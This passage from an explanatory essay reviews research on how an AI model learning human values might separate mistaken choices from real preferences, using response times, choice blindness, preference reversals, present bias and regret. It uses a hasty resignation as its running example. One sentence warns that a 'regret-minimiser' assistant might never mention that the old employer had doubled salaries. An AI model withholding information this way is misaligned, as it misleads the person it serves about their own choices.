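The method was better at finding a person's favourite option than methods that used choices alone, but the test used simulated people, whose behaviour came from models the researchers had fitted to three real datasets.

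The largest reported gains come from simulated response times. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that, when preferences are strong, a learner's errors grow exponentially with the size of the rewards if it uses only choices, but polynomially if it also uses response times. They tested the method on a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, but simulated both the choices and the times. Their main analysis also assumes that everyone has the same reward function and a known threshold.

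Measured response times have given smaller and less consistent gains. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan used data from 100 people who each made about 141 choices between a smaller sum of money now and ten dollars later. They fitted a model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the rest. The model was wrong 7.5 percent of the time when it used choices alone and 6.3 percent when it also used response times. With response times, the model also rated almost 90 percent of the people as more patient. A learner using only choices might therefore overestimate how impulsive people are.

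In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 30 students to compare phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded what they looked at. Their best model used both response time and attention, and was 11.2 percent more accurate than one that used only choices. Of the three models that added response time alone, one did slightly worse than the choice-only model on one of the two measures. The researchers acknowledged that a fast answer might reflect a clear preference or a rushed decision.

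Response times did not help in one test on the kind of data developers use to train chatbots. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) built a method that ranks each person's choices from fastest to slowest and treats the fastest as the strongest preferences. With simulated times, it matched the usual method using only 61 to 83 percent as much data. But it performed poorly with real times from 227 people who had compared chatbot answers. These people also rated each answer and justified their preferences, so the recorded times may have included much more than the choice itself. Agreement between different raters was a better guide to the strength of a preference.

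### What a learner must know about the threshold

A high v/a can come from either a strong preference or a low threshold. In the table above, the ratio is 0.2 for the careful person with a weak preference and 0.67 for the hasty person with an equally weak one, so the hasty person's preference looks more than three times as strong. Real thresholds can differ this much. When Li and colleagues fitted their model to 42 people choosing between gambles for food, the thresholds ranged from 0.715 to 2.467. If the least and most careful of these people had the same preference, it would look about three and a half times as strong in the least careful.

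A learner can separate v from a if it sees the same person face the same choice many times. The frequency of each choice gives the product av, and the ratio above gives v/a. Multiplying the two gives v². For the hasty person, this is 0.06 × 0.67 = 0.04, so v is 0.2, the correct value. But estimating a choice rate of 53 percent to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,000 answers, and no one makes a decision like resigning that often.

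Another approach is to pool answers from many people. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to recover both an unknown threshold and a group's average preference, even if each person answers only once. Their proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times to adapt to people whose rewards the model has not seen, but fixes the threshold in advance. If thresholds vary, these methods may give too much weight to people who answer hastily.

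Even the calculation for one person assumes a noise size of 1. If someone's v, a and noise all doubled, their choices and response times would stay the same. Response times therefore don't remove the need for assumptions about how people choose, and comparing people requires the further assumption that their thoughts are equally noisy.

Comparing one person's choices with each other, as Kaufmann and colleagues do, avoids most of these problems. It requires only that the person was about equally careful each time. This is plausible for 30 choices between phone contracts made in a row, but much less plausible for choices made on a calm morning and an angry afternoon. The threshold can also fall for reasons unrelated to emotion, such as a deadline or other decisions waiting to be made. An assistant therefore needs some evidence that the person was as careful as usual before it treats a quick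 resignation as a sign of strong feeling.

The assistant also needs to know when the decision began. In an experiment, the clock starts when the options appear on the screen. With a resignation, the assistant sees only the request to send the letter. The person may have been thinking about leaving for years, with the evidence for it slowly building toward the threshold until one more insult pushed it over. The assistant would then measure two minutes for a decision that, in the model's terms, took years.

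### Can explaining a choice make it worse?

The person who resigned also gave no reason beyond "I just knew". An assistant might treat this as a warning sign and ask them to explain. Experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson suggest that explaining a choice can change it, sometimes for the worse.

In 1991, Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The other students' ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The average was 0.11 for those who gave reasons.

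Experts may not be a good standard for someone else's taste. A 1993 study by Wilson and colleagues instead measured people's satisfaction with their own choices. In the study, 43 women chose a poster to take home from a selection of art prints and humorous posters. Of those who first explained their preferences, 36 percent took a humorous poster, compared with 5 percent of those who didn't. When the researchers phoned a few weeks later, the women who had explained their preferences were less satisfied with their posters.

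Wilson proposes that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their preferences to match. It is easier to say why a caption is funny than why a painting is beautiful. Similarly, someone asked to justify leaving a job might talk mainly about salary because it is easy to compare, then start to treat it as more important than it is to them.

Both experiments were small, and later researchers have mostly varied the task instead of repeating them exactly, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect also depends on the type of judgement. Rachel McMackin and Paul Slovic reported in 2000 that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating the length of a coastline. Resigning involves both kinds of judgement, so explaining the decision might distort someone's sense of whether they would enjoy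 living abroad, but help them work out how long their savings would last.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

A fluent explanation is not strong evidence either. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but on some trials used a card trick to hand over the other one. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13 percent of these trials, and in no more than 26 percent even counting those who said later that they had suspected something.

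The rest explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

The finding has replicated well. Hall, Johansson and colleagues found it again among supermarket shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea. An independent group led by Fumihiko Taya reported in 2014 that fewer than half of their participants noticed a swapped face. Participants also rated a face as more attractive after explaining why they had supposedly chosen it. An assistant that presses someone for a reason could therefore help create the preference it is trying to measure.

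These experiments mostly involve choices that matter little to people. Someone who had decided to stay in their job would certainly notice if the assistant told them they had resigned, but they might still be wrong about why they decided to stay. Choice blindness shows that people can give a convincing reason without any access to what caused their choice, and this could happen with important choices too.

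### Does unconscious thought decide better?

In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues concluded that complex decisions are better left to unconscious thought. They gave people information about four cars, one of which had the most good features. Some people then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others spent the time solving anagrams. When there were 12 facts about each car, about 60 percent of those who solved anagrams chose the best car, compared with fewer than 25 percent of those who thought about the choice.

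Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested this claim in 2015 with 399 people, under the conditions that earlier research suggested were most likely to show the effect, and found that distraction gave no advantage. They also combined earlier studies and found that the positive results came mainly from small samples. Their findings remove one argument for trusting a sudden decision about something as complex as emigrating, but they don't show that sudden decisions are worse than careful ones.

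"I just knew" is therefore weak evidence about whether a choice reflects what someone values. A more detailed answer would not reliably distinguish someone like Arpaly's Emily from someone in a bad mood, because people can invent good explanations for either kind of choice.

Reasons are more useful for uncovering false beliefs. If the person says a friend abroad has a job waiting for them, the assistant can suggest confirming the offer before it sends the letter. This helps even if the job was not the real reason they wanted to leave.

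## When someone reverses a choice, which choice was the mistake?

A reversal shows that two of a person's choices conflict, but not which was the mistake. Suppose the employee who resigned on an angry afternoon asks the assistant the next morning to withdraw the letter. A rule of trusting the most recent choice would favor withdrawing it, but on the previous afternoon the same rule would have favored the resignation over the employee's years of staying.

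Here a mistake is a choice the person would give up after seeing that it conflicts with another of their choices and understanding why. People reverse their choices when someone asks the question in a different form, when the outcome gets closer, or when they reconsider. A learner can infer different things from each kind of reversal.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose one bet but put a higher price on another. In one pair from their research, the safer bet gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The riskier bet gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Both were worth about $3.85 on average. Many people chose the safer bet from pairs like this, then asked for more money to sell the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people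 did this every time they chose the safer bet.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that weak incentives or careless answers explained the result. In 1979, they paid people according to their answers and found the same pattern.

A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning it. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sum of cash. They traced about two-thirds of the reversals to people overpricing the riskier bet, naming a price higher than a sum they would have taken instead of the bet. This suggests the price was the mistake, but the test uses choices as the standard for judging prices. Someone who trusted prices more could conclude that people had chosen badly.

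Keeping a secure job is like taking the safer bet, and starting a new life abroad is like taking the riskier one. An employee might choose to stay, yet demand more money to give up the chance of emigrating than to give up the job. A value learner would infer that they prefer staying if it used their choices, but that they prefer emigrating if it used their prices. Neither answer has to be impulsive, and asking both questions again would only confirm that the answers conflict.

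### Choosing in advance and on the spot

People can reverse a choice over time even when the question stays the same. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam. A week ahead, each person chose between healthy snacks (apples and bananas) and unhealthy ones (chocolate bars, crisps and nuts). When the researchers brought the snacks, they let people choose again. People chose unhealthy snacks far more often on the spot than they had in advance.

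The experiment also showed that plans can go wrong, even though this reversal looks like temptation overcoming a sensible one. Some people made their advance choice right after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. The hungry ones chose more unhealthy snacks for the following week, and this effect was separate from that of how hungry they could expect to be then. People choosing on the day know how hungry they are but face temptation. Choosing a week earlier avoids the temptation, but they have to guess how hungry they will be, and their current appetite affects the guess.

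Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to an "intrapersonal empathy gap", an idea they take from the economist George Loewenstein. People find it hard to imagine being in a physical or emotional state other than their current one. In the afternoon, the employee may be unable to imagine feeling content at work again. The next morning, the same gap may lead them to underestimate how much the job upsets them when they are there.

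Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, studied the same conflict in two grocery delivery programmes. *sadoff samek and sprenger 2015 on food* (2016), an outline of an early version of the study, describes customers who had $10 a week to spend on ten items from a list of 20 foods, half of them healthy. They chose their food in advance and could change the selection later. Sadoff and colleagues found that the advance and later choices differed substantially.

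The researchers measured the customers' welfare by the advance choices, then by the immediate ones, and then by unambiguous choices, which are those that do not conflict. They did not decide beforehand which set was right. A value learner could also rely on unambiguous choices. If a customer always prefers apples to crisps but switches between crisps and chocolate, the learner can keep the first ranking and leave the second open. This avoids taking sides but gives no guidance about the disputed choice.

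### Does proximity explain the change of mind?

Studies generally find that people give extra weight to immediate rewards, an effect called present bias. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang combined 81 estimates of b, the extra discount people apply to everything in the future, where a value of 1 means no present bias. The average was 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. Results showing strong bias were more likely to be published, and correcting for this raised the overall figure to 0.87. Another meta-analysis that year, by Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer, examined 220 estimates from a single type of experiment and also found present bias on average, with large differences between studies.

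An average cannot show why a particular person changed their mind. The economist Yoram Halevy addressed this in a 2015 paper by separating present bias, the pull of immediate rewards, from other changes over time. Suppose someone can have $100 in four weeks or $110 in five, and chooses the $110. Four weeks later, they switch to the $100, which they can now have immediately. Either present bias or an unexpected bill would explain the switch.

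To distinguish these explanations, a researcher also has to ask people on the first day whether they want $100 now or $110 in a week. Someone with present bias should take the $100 then too. If they take the $110, they had no special preference for immediate money that day, so something else must have changed by the time they switched. At least half of Halevy's subjects did not reverse their choices over time. About half of those who did had shown no special preference for immediate money. Their circumstances or tastes may have changed, or they may have answered carelessly.

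Even among people who stuck to their choices, about a quarter favoured one answer when the money was immediate and another when it was delayed. A learner that looked only for reversals would have missed them.

An assistant could rarely run such a test on a resignation, because it would need to have asked the employee beforehand about both leaving immediately and leaving later. Suppose an employee said in January that they would turn down a chance to leave, whether it came that day or in a month, and then left in March. Present bias would be a poor explanation. If the assistant had asked only about leaving in a month, it could not rule out present bias.

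### Who accepts a commitment?

People sometimes give up the chance to change their minds. Economists often treat this as a sign of self-knowledge, because a person who expects to give in to temptation has a reason to remove it. If someone blocks a choice in advance, the learner might infer that the person considers it a mistake.

When Sadoff and colleagues let customers commit to their advance grocery choices, about half did. But those who committed had tended to make more consistent choices beforehand. The researchers suggest that people with larger self-control problems are less likely to know about them. In that case, a learner that relied on commitments to identify these problems would miss many of the people who most needed a commitment. Someone may have a bad temper, for example, without ever having asked for protection against it.

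Accepting a commitment can also be noise. In a study published in 2022, Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues offered contracts to 1,248 gym members. Some contracts rewarded people for going to the gym more often and others for going less often, but neither kind paid more than people could get with no conditions. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, and few people can have a self-control problem in both directions. Acceptance was also hardly related to how inconsistent people were, or believed they were. Demand for the contracts fell when the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their inconsistency.

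A request such as "don't let me resign when I'm angry" is probably better evidence than ticking a box for a gym contract, because it is more specific and the person had to think of it unprompted. But it only shows what the person wanted when they made it, and they may have had good reasons to change their mind since.

### Impatience is not impulsiveness

Researchers often measure impulsiveness by asking people to choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Van Baal, Walasek and colleagues, in *Impulsivity and self-control as timeless concepts*, argue that such choices measure something other than impulsiveness. In their account, impulsiveness means reacting without planning and without regard for the consequences, and self-control means following one's considered judgement against a temptation. Neither definition depends on whether the reward comes early or late.

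In one example, Charlie is buying a colleague's house for $1 million and plans to move in December. The colleague offers to let her move in October for another $25,000. She first decides to wait, then thinks about the trouble of moving twice and pays the extra. She has switched to the earlier reward, and paying so much for it makes her seem impatient. But she deliberated more over her second choice, so if either choice was impulsive, it was the first.

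Someone who accepts the default option on a pension form without considering their budget is choosing impulsively, even if the default favours the distant future by putting the largest share of their salary into the pension. Self-control can also favour the present. A child who thinks they ought to eat an apple now, but would love two marshmallows in ten minutes, needs self-control to take the apple.

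A sudden resignation can therefore be both impulsive and patient, if the person gives up this month's salary for a career that will take years to build. A learner could estimate someone's impatience perfectly and still not know whether they had thought the resignation through. Van Baal and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 27 studies that found no strong relationship between people's scores on impulsiveness questionnaires and their results on tasks that involve waiting for a reward. They recommend collecting information about people's motives, feelings and deliberation as well as their choices.

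### Showing people their own contradictions

An experimenter can also show someone both of their conflicting choices and ask what they want to do. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) with 110 people, mostly students, using six axioms (basic rules of consistent choice from decision theory). They counted a choice as a mistake if it broke an axiom and the person would not stand by it after understanding the conflict.

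People first decided whether to let each axiom determine their choices. If they accepted an axiom and the researchers later picked that decision for payment, the axiom would determine which gamble they received. Otherwise they would choose for themselves. The researchers also offered the opposite of each axiom, to check whether people would accept any rule. Under one opposite rule, someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, should prefer C to A. About 85 percent of people accepted each axiom, and about 10 percent accepted its opposite.

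They then made 33 choices between gambles, many of which earlier researchers had used to expose inconsistency. For example, someone offered a 20 percent chance of $10, a 40 percent chance of $6, or a 20 percent chance of $7 might pick the first, but switch to the second when the third is removed. The third gamble is plainly worse than the first, so removing it should make no difference. People who had accepted an axiom broke it 30 percent of the time, and people who had not accepted it broke it 24 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

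Finally, people saw each conflict on one screen, with the axiom beside their choices. They could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or leave everything as it was. Across 468 violations of axioms that people had accepted, they

- changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 percent,
- dropped the axiom and kept their choices in 13 percent,
- left the conflict in place in 37 percent, and
- did something else in 3 percent.

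When people resolved a conflict, they usually decided that the particular choice was wrong and the general principle was right, even though they had accepted the principle first. An employee who believes in never quitting without another job, and then quits without one, can likewise withdraw their resignation, give up the principle or live with the contradiction.

Some people may have left conflicts unresolved because they were content to be inconsistent, and others because they were tired. In another version of the experiment, where people had to pay $1 to make their own choice, they left 33 percent of conflicts in place at their first chance to revise their choices for an axiom and 65 percent at their last. Leaving a choice unchanged is therefore weak evidence that someone endorses it.

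Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people and only one axiom, independence. This axiom requires that if someone prefers A to B, they also prefer a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C. The results were much less favourable to the axiom. People changed their choices to fit it in 31 percent of violations, but they changed them to fit its opposite at the same rate. Some people may have deferred to whichever rule they were shown.

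People who scored lower on a cognitive reflection test, which uses puzzles with tempting wrong answers, more often changed their choices to fit the independence axiom (36 percent) than dropped the axiom (17 percent). People who scored higher did each about equally often. If careful reflection reveals which choice was the mistake, the higher scorers' decisions should probably count for more, and they did not favour the axiom.

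### Two of the six axioms hold up

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data and reproduced the published figures exactly. But the original analysis had treated every violation as independent, although some people contributed many violations and some axioms had more gambles than others. Bayle and colleagues corrected for repeated answers from the same person, then tested separately for each axiom whether people fixed violations of it more often than violations of its opposite.

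| Axiom | What it requires | Accepted the axiom | Changed choices to fit it | More than for its opposite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Keep your choice when an option you rejected is removed | 83% | 78% | Yes |
| Transitivity | If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 83% | 66% | Yes |
| Consistency | Choose the same way each time | 85% | 79% | Not clearly |
| Branch independence | Ignore a part that both gambles share | 82% | 55% | Not clearly |
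| Independence | Keep your preference when both gambles are mixed with a third | 83% | 34% | Not clearly |
| Dominance | Take the gamble with better chances of higher prizes | 90% | 29% | Not clearly |

"Not clearly" does not mean that people reject the axiom. For consistency, there were seven violations to compare with, because only 5 percent of people had accepted its opposite. People corrected 79 percent of their own inconsistencies and may well have considered them mistakes. The evidence against independence is stronger because the larger online experiment also found no difference. According to Bayle and colleagues, experiments by Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse found that people keep violating independence even after reading arguments for it from Savage, who had reversed his own choice.

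Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the axiom about irrelevant alternatives. People fixed 21 percent of their violations of the axiom and 7 percent of their violations of its opposite. This supports the original finding, but the effect was much smaller than in the laboratory, and people left most violations unchanged. Also, 51 percent of people accepted the opposite axiom, compared with 12 percent in the laboratory, so it is possible that many didn't understand what they were accepting.

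The researchers suggest that people correct violations of simple axioms and overlook violations of complicated ones. If so, an unrevised choice could be a mistake that the person can't see, even when shown the explanation. It could equally be a considered rejection of the axiom, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

### A different design, a different answer

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed the procedure and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They suspected that the axioms had looked more attractive beside absurd opposites, so they left the opposites out. They also called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules, and let people revise all their choices, including those that fitted the axiom. The main analysis covered 237 people and four axioms. On average, 61 percent of people accepted an axiom, with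 acceptance ranging from 83 percent for dominance to 40 percent for branch independence.

The gambles also gave people a reason to break the axioms. In one pair, the prizes depended on a random number:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20 percent chance of €30, but the first gives a 42 percent chance of €9 and the second only 38 percent. Dominance therefore requires choosing the first. Yet if the outcome in the last column occurs, someone who chose the first wins nothing and knows the second would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret could sensibly choose the second.

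Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and changing their choices to fit it. They called it intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. Of the violations that clearly fit one of these groups, 70 percent were intentional and 30 percent were mistakes.

Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from which people each team counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck examined violations only by people who had accepted the axiom at the start, which leaves out those who never wanted to follow it. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, from 73 to 43 percent in the case of transitivity.

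Their own classification leans the other way. When someone breaks an axiom and then changes nothing, the violation counts as intentional if they had rejected the axiom and as unclear if they had accepted it. Inaction can therefore add to the intentional violations but never to the mistakes. In about 71 percent of the violations they call intentional, the person had rejected the axiom from the start, and some of these people may have had no interest in revising anything.

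A value learner that showed people their contradictions would face the same problem. The answers would depend partly on whether it presented the principle as a rule or a suggestion, whether it gave a reason for breaking the principle, and how it interpreted silence.

### Asking how sure someone is

An assistant might ask how confident the person is, rather than present a contradiction, and treat doubt as a sign of error. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues tested this idea in *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (2026), using experiments with more than 4,000 people. They call a choice improvable if someone with the chooser's goals and information, but a perfect ability to pursue those goals, would choose differently.

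People with low confidence in a choice often did not think they could have chosen better. Some were unsure whether a gamble would pay off but had no doubt that it was the right one to take. Others found the options almost equally good, or were unsure what they ought to care about. Similarly, someone may be very unsure how life abroad will turn out but certain that they want to try it.

Bernheim and colleagues compared two ways of finding errors. One treats low confidence in a choice as a sign of error. The other gives people tasks that look like gambles but carry no risk, so that one answer is objectively best. If people make the same pattern of choices in these tasks and in real gambles, the pattern in the gambles may also be an error. Matching patterns suggested that reluctance to take small risks was an error, but low confidence suggested that the lack of this reluctance was. The match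 was also much weaker among people who understood that the riskless tasks carried no risk. Checking whether people understood the facts of their decision was more reliable, but it missed many errors.

### Moral preferences that shift between sessions

Even without prompting, some people gradually change how they decide. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues measured this by fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Of the 404 people, 147 were relatively stable in both their answers and their fitted models, and 153 were relatively unstable in both. AI models trained on an individual's answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one.

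Many of the more stable people relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. If they were getting tired, their early answers are the better guide, but if they were working out what mattered to them, the later ones are. People who took longer to answer tended to be less consistent, so it isn't clear that thinking longer made choices more stable. They may have taken longer because they found the choices difficult.

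### When the later choice is the better guide

Suppose there is one right answer for the person and it has not changed. Let q₁ be the probability that their earlier answer is right and q₂ the probability that their later one is. If there are two options, the answers differ and the errors are independent, the probability that the later answer is right is

q₂(1 − q₁) / [q₂(1 − q₁) + q₁(1 − q₂)]

When two answers conflict and both are equally reliable, the later one is right half the time, so the learner has no reason to prefer it. If the earlier answer is right 80 percent of the time and the later one 90 percent, the later answer is right in 69 percent of conflicts. For the learner to be 95 percent sure of the later answer, it would have to be right about 99 percent of the time, with the earlier one still at 80 percent.

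Nobody can measure q₁ and q₂ from the choices alone, because that would require knowing the right answers. The learner needs some other reason to think that the person's judgement improved, and the best one is that the person learned a fact they consider relevant and nothing else changed. If the employee withdraws the resignation after discovering that the friend's job offer was never real, the later choice is the better guide to what they want in those circumstances.

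Having more information does not guarantee this. The employee might also withdraw the letter because the manager called to say how disappointed everyone was. The employee would then know more than the day before, but would also be under new pressure. And if their values changed overnight, both choices could have been right when they made them.

The rule fails when someone keeps going back and forth. If the employee resigns on three afternoons and withdraws the letter each following morning, whether the later choice is to resign or to stay depends only on when the assistant stops observing.

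## Does later regret show that a choice was a mistake?

Later regret is usually weak evidence that a choice was a mistake, meaning a choice that the person had good reason to avoid, given what they valued and could have known at the time. Regret also depends on luck, on which alternatives come to mind and on when someone asks. It could still be useful to a value learner, because people can regret choices they can no longer reverse. For example, someone who emigrated may still regret leaving long after their old employer has filled the job.

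### Regret as a normative assumption

*Normative assumptions regret* proposes that a learner should treat feelings and expressions of regret as accurate information about a person's rewards. This rule is a normative assumption, so observation can't justify it.

In the essay's example of the rule, someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy after getting the sword and unhappy after getting the phone. The rule lets the learner conclude that they prefer the sword. Without it, the learner could infer nothing about the gifts from these statements, because the person might simply enjoy saying "I'm happy" while holding a sword.

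Even then, the person might be someone who always does the opposite of what they want. They would want the sword, want to lie about it, and tell the truth only because their attempts to lie always fail. To make this explanation unlikely, the learner has to see that the person's actions repeatedly match their stated wishes, and it has to prefer simple explanations.

The rule also needs exceptions. People praise disappointing presents when the relative who gave them is in the room, and an employee who needs a reference may tell a former manager that they regret leaving. If the learner must know all these exceptions in advance, it still has to solve the original problem of separating errors from preferences. The essay suggests asking people which expressions of regret are likely to be genuine, and assuming that their answers are correct. A follow-up, *Normative assumptions answers emotions and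 narratives*, considers trusting what people say more generally, but people also lie, mislead and leave things out.

The essay also warns against creating a "regret-minimiser". An assistant that only tried to keep regret low might never mention that the old employer had since doubled everyone's salary.

### Do people regret actions or inactions more?

In an example by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Paul keeps his shares in company A and later learns that company B would have earned him more. George switches from B to A and learns the same thing. Both men own the same shares and missed the same gain, but most people think George feels more regret. A learner that measured mistakes by regret would rate George's choice as worse.

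When people look back over their lives, however, their biggest regrets are usually about things they failed to do. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec tried to reconcile these findings in *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* (1994), and concluded that actions hurt more in the short term and inactions in the long run. In one of their studies, 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York, thought of the action and the inaction they most regretted, both from the past week and from their whole lives. For the past week, 17 people regretted the action more and 15 the inaction. For their whole lives, 5 regretted the action more and 27 the inaction.

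Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman repeated four of the 1994 studies with 988 people online and published mixed results in 2022. *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction* (Yeung, 2021) gives the effect sizes, on a scale where 0 means no effect. In two of the studies, people judged the regrets of characters in a scenario. The pattern reappeared in both, but the short-term effects fell from 0.53 in each to 0.23 and 0.24, and the long-term effects fell from 0.28 and 0.24 to 0.15 and 0.10. In the study of people's own regrets, the long-term effect fell from 0.56 to 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The evidence about what people believe about regret therefore replicated better than the evidence about what they feel.

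Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, returned to the study that had failed. A museum in Chicago invited visitors to write down one thing they regretted doing and one thing they regretted not doing. Some considered the last few days and others their whole lives. They then hung their card on one of two pegs to show which regret was stronger. The researchers analysed cards from 2,600 people. The action was the stronger regret for 58 percent of those considering the last few days and 51 percent of those considering their whole lives.

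The shift is small, though too large to be chance in a sample of this size, and inactions did not dominate lifetime regrets as they had in Ithaca. Richardson and Gilovich call the result a partial replication and suspect that many visitors were too young to have built up regrets about missed chances.

In a survey of adults, *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets* found that people named more regrets about inaction than about action, but felt the regrets about action slightly more intensely. It found no sign that regret about inaction grows with time or that regret about action fades.

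Regrets about actions and inactions may also feel different. Kahneman thought that long-term regrets about inaction were mostly wistful and not very painful. Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman (1998) partly settled this dispute in three joint studies. In *Varieties of regret*, they report that regrets about actions mainly involved "hot" emotions such as anger, while regrets about inactions involved both wistfulness and despair. Someone who is glad they stayed in their job can still feel wistful about the life they might have had abroad. A learner that asked only for a regret score could mistake this wistfulness for a judgement that staying was wrong.

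### Guilt fades and missing out does not

Regret may also depend on whether a person gave in to temptation or resisted it. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz asked 63 airport travellers and park visitors to recall a choice between work and pleasure, made either in the past week or at least five years earlier. Each person rated how they now felt about it from 1 to 7.

| | Past week | Five or more years ago |
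|---|---|---|
| Chose work: regret | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Chose work: feeling of missing out | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Chose pleasure: regret | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Chose pleasure: guilt | 3.4 | 1.7 |

In another study, students thinking about the previous week's winter break mostly wished they had worked, studied or saved more, while those thinking about the previous year's break mostly wished they had travelled, spent and enjoyed themselves more. A group of 24 alumni, looking back 40 years, regretted too much self-control even more strongly. Keinan and Kivetz explain that this happens because guilt fades. One evening of work seems harmless because there will be other parties, but after years of such evenings people notice how much they have missed.

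The samples were small, and people chose which decisions to recall. Someone who still remembers working one evening five years ago may have missed a wedding or a last visit to a friend, whereas someone recalling an evening of work last week may have missed only a film. This difference could explain some of the apparent growth in regret.

### Asking after a week and after ten years

Suppose one learner asks the person who resigned how much they regret it after a week, and another asks after ten years. Both use a scale from 1 to 7 and count the choice as a mistake if the score is above 4. The scores below are invented to follow the pattern Gilovich and Medvec proposed. They include the scores the same person would have given if they had stayed.

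| | Regret after a week | Regret after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Resigns and moves abroad | 5 | 2 |
| Stays in the job | 2 | 5 |

Suppose someone resigns from a job, regrets it a week later, and is glad of it ten years later. A system that learns from the person's answer after a week would classify resigning as a mistake, but if it learned from the answer after ten years, it would classify resigning as the right choice. Both answers are honest, and the rule "regretted choices are mistakes" doesn't specify which date to use. Developers would be tempted to ask early, because few of them can wait ten years for an answer.

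None of the studies above followed one choice for ten years, so nobody knows how often a person's scores cross in this way. The learner also can't simply correct for the expected pattern. Guilt about resigning for an afternoon's relief might fade, because that choice resembles choosing pleasure over work. Leaving a comfortable job for six years of medical training is more like choosing work over pleasure, so regret about it might grow.

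### Bad luck and the alternatives that come to mind

People regret bad luck as well as bad decisions. Suppose 100 people resign after careful preparation, and each has an 80 percent chance that the move works out. Another 100 resign without checking anything, and each has a 20 percent chance that it does. If people feel regret exactly when things go badly, 20 of the careful people and 80 of the careless ones will regret resigning. A learner that relies on regret would classify 20 sound decisions as mistakes and miss 20 real mistakes that turned out well.

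People can regret even choices that more thought could not have improved. Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues, in *What You See is What You Regret* (2026), had 48 people play a mining game in which they picked one of 36 identical-looking blocks to look for an emerald. In half of the losing rounds, people first made a shortlist of between 1 and 16 blocks. Making a shortlist did not improve their chances, but it raised their regret by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Regret about not having chosen the winning block rose even more. Each extra block on the shortlist lowered regret by about 0.9 points.

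Petrova and colleagues conclude that regret depends on which alternatives hold a person's attention. A single alternative draws more attention than one of sixteen. They found a similar effect in a roulette game when the screen displayed a few "hot" numbers. They also question the usual contrast between action and inaction, because people who had clearly acted still regretted what they had not chosen more than what they had chosen. The game had tiny stakes, and asking about both kinds of regret after every loss may have encouraged people to think about what might have been.

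The finding matters for an assistant that discusses a choice and later asks about regret. If the assistant had suggested a transfer to another office before sending the resignation letter, the person might be more likely to think of the transfer when life abroad went badly. It would then record regret that its suggestion had helped cause, even if the transfer would have been worse.

### Can people predict their regret?

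A learner might ask people to predict their regret instead of waiting for it, but these predictions also depend on how long ago the choice was made. Keinan and Kivetz (2008), in *Remedying Hyperopia*, told train travellers about one person who had gone on holiday and another who had worked for extra income. When the choices were a day old, 43 percent thought the one who had worked would feel more regret, compared with 72 percent when the choices were 20 years old.

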